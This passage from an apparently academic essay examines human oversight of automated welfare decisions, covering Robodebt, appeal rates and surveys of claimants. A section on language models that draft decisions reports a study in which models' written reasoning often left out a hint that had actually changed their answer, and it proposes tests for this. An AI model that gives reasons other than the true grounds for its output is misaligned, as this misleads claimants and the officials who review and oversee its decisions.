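Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence comes mainly from badly designed jobs. On this view, people can check a machine if they have enough time, information that the machine did not supply, authority to depart from its answer, and no reason to fear punishment for doing so. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the first three conditions helped in Allegheny County. The staff heard the call themselves and had time to open the original records, which were correct even when the model had read them as zeros. They had also learned the job before the model was introduced, so they knew how to judge a case without a score.

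These explanations are reasonable, but most rest on what happened in a few places rather than on a comparison in which only one condition changed.

| Condition | Evidence | Tested by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Research in other fields links time pressure to over-reliance; Polish clerks said they lacked time | In other fields |
| Independent information | Allegheny staff could read the original records | No |
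| Authority to depart | Allegheny staff dropped 34% of flagged cases, though this needed a supervisor's approval | No |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Polish clerks feared their supervisors | No |
| Experience without the tool | Allegheny staff had it | No |
| An explanation of the advice | Made no difference to Dutch police officers' trust | Yes |

HMRC's Child Benefit scheme is close to a test of the effect of independent information, because HMRC went from checking payroll records before suspending payments to checking them afterwards. But several other things also changed.

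The evidence on penalties is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automation when they had to account for their performance. The Polish clerks also expected to account for their decisions, but this made them rely on the program more. The difference may lie in what people have to explain. A pilot has to explain a crash whether or not she followed the instruments, but a clerk whose supervisor asks only about overrides can avoid questions by never overriding the program. An authority could remove this incentive by reviewing equal numbers of accepted and rejected proposals and treating a wrongly accepted cut as seriously as a wrongly rejected one.

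Officials who can check a program well may lose that ability over time. AUTO-WELF reports that many caseworkers lose knowledge of their own field as their work becomes more automated. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had never worked without the score would have spotted its mistakes. Officials could preserve the skill by deciding some cases before they see the computer's proposal. Doing this for 50 out of every 1,000 cases would keep them in practice and let the authority regularly compare their judgement with the program's.

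Meeting these conditions costs money. In the invented office with 400 unanswered letters, an official who spent 20 minutes on each case, enough to read the file and try a telephone number, would need about 133 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The authority had given her one hour. If it is unwilling to pay for the other 132, Green is right that her signature protects the authority and does nothing for the woman in hospital. Even if it does pay, he would ask it to plant some errors and show that she finds them, which seems a fair demand before anyone's income depends on her.

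### When a language model drafts the decision

A language model changes the checker's task because it supplies arguments as well as an answer. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, the referee has less time and starts with the model's account of the evidence. She can still read the transcript and documents if she has time.

The model needs two tests. The first checks whether it reaches the right result, which requires cases with an agreed answer. Good marks on legal exam questions would not be enough, because an exam supplies all the facts, and the hospital case depended on a fact that nobody had put in the file. The second checks whether the reasons in the draft are the ones that produced the result, as the reason test requires.

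*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of the second kind. The researchers gave two language models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning explained the answer in another way.

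The study did not use benefit cases, and both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for the models an authority would buy today. The method would still work well for benefit cases. A tester could take a file in which the model recommends suspension "because the claimant supplied no medical evidence", add a hospital letter and run it again. If the model still recommends suspension but gives another reason, the original letter to the claimant would have sent her looking for a document that could not have saved her payment. The result can be ambiguous, because a decision can have two sufficient grounds, in which case the first letter should have stated both.

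Testers should also change details that don't appear in the draft, such as the claimant's name, nationality or fluency in writing. Suppose they run 500 suspension cases twice, once with a Dutch name and once with a Moroccan one, and the recommendation changes in 20. They should also run some files twice without changing anything, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the recommendation changes in only 2 of 500 identical files, the name probably caused most of the 20 changes, whatever reasons the drafts contain.

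The Dutch teacher experiment used much the same method on people. It could show that ethnicity influenced the citizens as a group, but not which of them would have decided differently about a teacher of another ethnicity. An authority can run the test on a language model for every claimant before stopping their payments.

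## What claimants and the public say, and how many people contest a cut

Tests can measure how many mistakes a program makes, but an authority must decide how many to accept in return for faster decisions. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people about this trade-off, many of whom were receiving benefits.

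### Speed against wrongful refusals

The researchers recruited everyone online and ran three studies:

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice | Official or AI program | Official or AI program | One of two AI programs |
| Program's speed | 1–6 weeks faster than an official's 8 weeks | 0–3 weeks faster than 4 weeks | Up to 50% faster than 40 working days |
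| Wrongful refusals | 5–30% more than an official | 0–20% more | Up to 50% more than an official's 30% |

In the first two studies, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the official) to 100 (definitely the program). About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants answered from a taxpayer's point of view and taxpayers from a claimant's.

For each week saved, Americans would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals, and British participants would accept 5. Claimants were less willing than others to let the program decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The gap is small on a 100-point scale, but it ran in the same direction for every combination of speed and accuracy. Claimants made up only a fifth of the first American sample, so they lowered its average by little more than one point, and a government that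 consulted the whole population would hardly notice that they disagreed.

Non-claimants also overestimated how keen claimants were on the program, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK. The British participants earned 3p for every close guess, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed another benefit in the past, made no detectable difference. American claimants' guesses about non-claimants were 4.8 points too low, while British claimants' guesses were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

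The third study measured how much each feature affected the choice between two programs. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, but claimants only 11 points more likely. A 50 per cent increase in wrongful refusals made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose it and claimants 58 points less likely. Claimants cared much less about speed than non-claimants did, although they are the ones who wait. Perhaps they expect a quick refusal to lead to a slow appeal, but the study did not test this.

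All three studies asked about new applications, where a faster decision may bring the money sooner. A faster cut only makes claimants lose money sooner, so they would have even less reason to accept extra mistakes in exchange for speed.

### What the British public says

For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI, including assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. Only 18% had heard of this use. 47% thought it beneficial and 59% were concerned about it, so some must have been both. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned.

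Two years earlier, 44% of the public had been concerned. The two surveys drew their samples differently, so the increase is only rough evidence of a trend.

The most common worries about AI in welfare were that staff would rely on it too much and that it would not account for individual differences (60% each). A lack of transparency worried 54%. But 52% thought AI would make decisions faster and easier, and 39% expected less human error.

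When asked about AI decisions in general, 62% of respondents thought the decisions should always come with an explanation, and 37% wanted humans to make them. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. The survey had told people that it may not always be possible to explain an AI system's decision. That may be true of a complicated statistical model, but a program that compares a wage with an income limit can be both accurate and easy to explain.

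### The human, the explanation and the outcome

A person who says she wants a human to decide may want an explanation or a different result. Experiments can separate these wishes. When the British participants in the study by Dong and colleagues considered a program exactly as fast and accurate as an official, their average answer was 45.4. This is slightly on the official's side of the midpoint, so they had a weak preference for a human as such.

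Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of reasons on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother seeking a daycare place and a student applying for a master's programme. Some participants learned that a human had decided and others that a computer had. They also received one of five kinds of explanation. For the woman in hospital, the letters might read:

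- **No reason:** We have suspended your benefit.
- **An empty reason:** We have suspended it under the applicable regulations.
- **The rule:** We may suspend benefits when documents do not arrive within 14 days.
- **The rule and the cause:** Your bank statements had not arrived by 16 March.
- **The rule and what would have changed the result:** If they had arrived by then, we would have continued your payments.

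Overall, people thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones. Both kinds seemed fairer when people were given reasons specific to the case, rather than a general rule or no reasons. Specific reasons helped automated decisions more, and in some cases almost eliminated the difference. Much of what people seem to want from a human decision may therefore be an explanation that fits their case.

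Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described a computerised loan procedure to 267 people. They varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's opinion of the information they received, and the right to contest improved their opinion of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect, though there were signs that it made the procedure seem less consistent and more open to bias.

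With 267 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from oversight. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier research in which more human oversight did make automated public decisions seem fairer, so the question remains open.

Neither experiment varied the outcome, although Yurrita and colleagues point out that people judge a procedure more favourably when it gives them what they wanted. If officials reviewed 1,000 cuts and restored 300 payments, any rise in claimants' fairness ratings might come entirely from the 300 people who got their money back. To find out what the officials' involvement contributed, a researcher would have to compare people whose cuts officials reviewed and upheld with similar people whose cuts no official had reviewed.

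A right of appeal also has a limited effect on what people will accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 65% would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions. But when Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that refused claimants could appeal to an official, this did not significantly change their preferences. The participants believed that the appeal existed, but it did not make them more willing to accept wrongful refusals. They may have doubted that many people would appeal.

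### How many people ask for a review

Those doubts would have been justified in Australia, where only about 400 of the 794,000 robodebts reached the external tribunal. Appealing to the tribunal was free and informal, but people first had to ask the department for an internal review. According to Carney, nobody knows how many gave up at that stage, because the department did not label Robodebt cases. Staff had to find the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission by searching debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings.

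More people appeal over Personal Independence Payment, a British benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability and that officials decide after a health assessment. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions reported that, of all its decisions on the benefit, people had appealed against about 10% and tribunals had overturned about 5%. Disappointed people appealed more often than the 10% suggests, because the total includes awards that nobody had reason to challenge.

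Claimants won roughly three quarters of the appeals that reached a hearing in 2019, and an appeal took around 30 weeks. Without her €210 a week, the woman in hospital would have been waiting for €6,300 by then. Americans who appealed over disability benefits waited longer, about 600 days on average for a hearing in 2017.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

The British figures do not show how many wrong decisions went unchallenged. They therefore do not establish that three quarters of the decisions were wrong, as a campaigner might argue, or that 95% were right, as a minister might.

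Suppose an authority makes 1,000 cuts, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. The success rate is 80%. If the reviewers always reach the right result, the number of wrong cuts depends on how many of the people who were wrongly cut appealed:

| Share of wrongly cut people who appeal | Wrong cuts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 4% |
| 50% | 80 | 8% |
| 20% | 200 | 20% |
| 5% | 800 | 80% |

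Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss some wrong cuts, the error rate in each row would be higher. The general calculation is:

wrong cuts = correct reversals ÷ (share of wrongly cut people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

An authority knows how many appeals succeeded, but to estimate how many of its decisions were wrong, it also needs to know what share of the people wrongly affected appealed and what share of their appeals succeeded. It usually knows neither, and a guess can be far off. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, there were 400 appeals. If all of them had succeeded, and an official had assumed that half of the people with wrongful debts appealed, she would have estimated that there were 800 wrongful debts. In fact, all 794,000 debts lacked a legal basis.

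A low success rate is no more reliable. As with South Africa's relief grant, it may mean either few mistakes or poor reviewers. To tell which, someone independent would have to examine a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody challenged.

### Why people stay silent

Some people, like the woman in hospital and many people with robodebts, never see the letter. Others learn about the decision but not how the authority made it. According to Carney, some successful tribunal applicants knew by February 2017 that a computer was involved in Robodebt, and the general public could have known by March 2018, but the details stayed secret. A former claimant who did not know that a program had averaged her wages might reasonably have concluded that she had made a mistake on a form years earlier. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose certain uses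 of automated decisions in their privacy policies. The policies do not have to explain how the programs work, and few people whose payment has just stopped will think to read them.

Even people who are sure the authority is wrong may not be able to prove it, as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair showed. Asking for a review also takes time and effort that a person may need to find food or look after a child. Researchers call such demands administrative burden, and Carney thinks they help explain why even an accessible tribunal receives so few cases.

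Fear is harder to measure. Claimants interviewed about German job centres described pressure from staff. There were too few of them to show how common this is, but their accounts suggest why someone might not contest a debt that could be wrong. To dispute €300, a claimant may have to send her bank statements to the same office that decides whether she gets paid next week. Even if she is entitled to all the money, she may worry about what the office will ask next.

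Better letters would solve only part of the problem. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people subject to algorithmic decisions wanted help understanding and challenging the decision, and a clear account of who was responsible. A claimants' adviser could provide much of this help before the money stopped, if the authority gave people enough notice to find one.

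A small number of appeals could still protect everyone if each successful appeal led the authority to correct the same mistake in other cases. Australia has tried to make this happen since Robodebt. The leaders of its new Administrative Review Tribunal can refer a recurring problem to the department responsible, which has three months to report what it has done. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned how the department had assigned people's earnings to fortnights. The department had already paused recovery of debts affected by a ruling on this issue, but the Administrative Review Council, which can investigate such problems, declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not discover that the department was also unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' payments. A tribunal can refer only the problems it finds, and it relies largely on appellants to raise them.

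### How far a preference is evidence of a right

Surveys are good evidence of what people care about, and claimants' answers are especially useful because other people predict them badly. This evidence matters for Vredenburgh's account of the right to an explanation, which requires a weighty and widespread interest. The British survey and the German experiment both suggest that many people have such an interest in reasons about their own case. There is weaker evidence that they have an equally strong interest in having a human make the decision.

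But what people prefer does not establish what the authority owes someone. Even if 90% of the public approved of the authority suspending benefits without explanation, the woman in hospital would still need to know the reason for her suspension to dispute it. Most of that 90% would lose no income under the policy. Even claimants may express a preference without knowing what the choices involve, as most people in the British survey did when they judged a use of AI they had never heard of.

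Perceived fairness is also a poor test of whether an explanation is true. Participants in the German experiment could not check whether the reasons they read were the real reasons for the decision. An authority could use a language model to write thousands of personal, considerate letters that recipients rate highly, even if the model invented the reasons.
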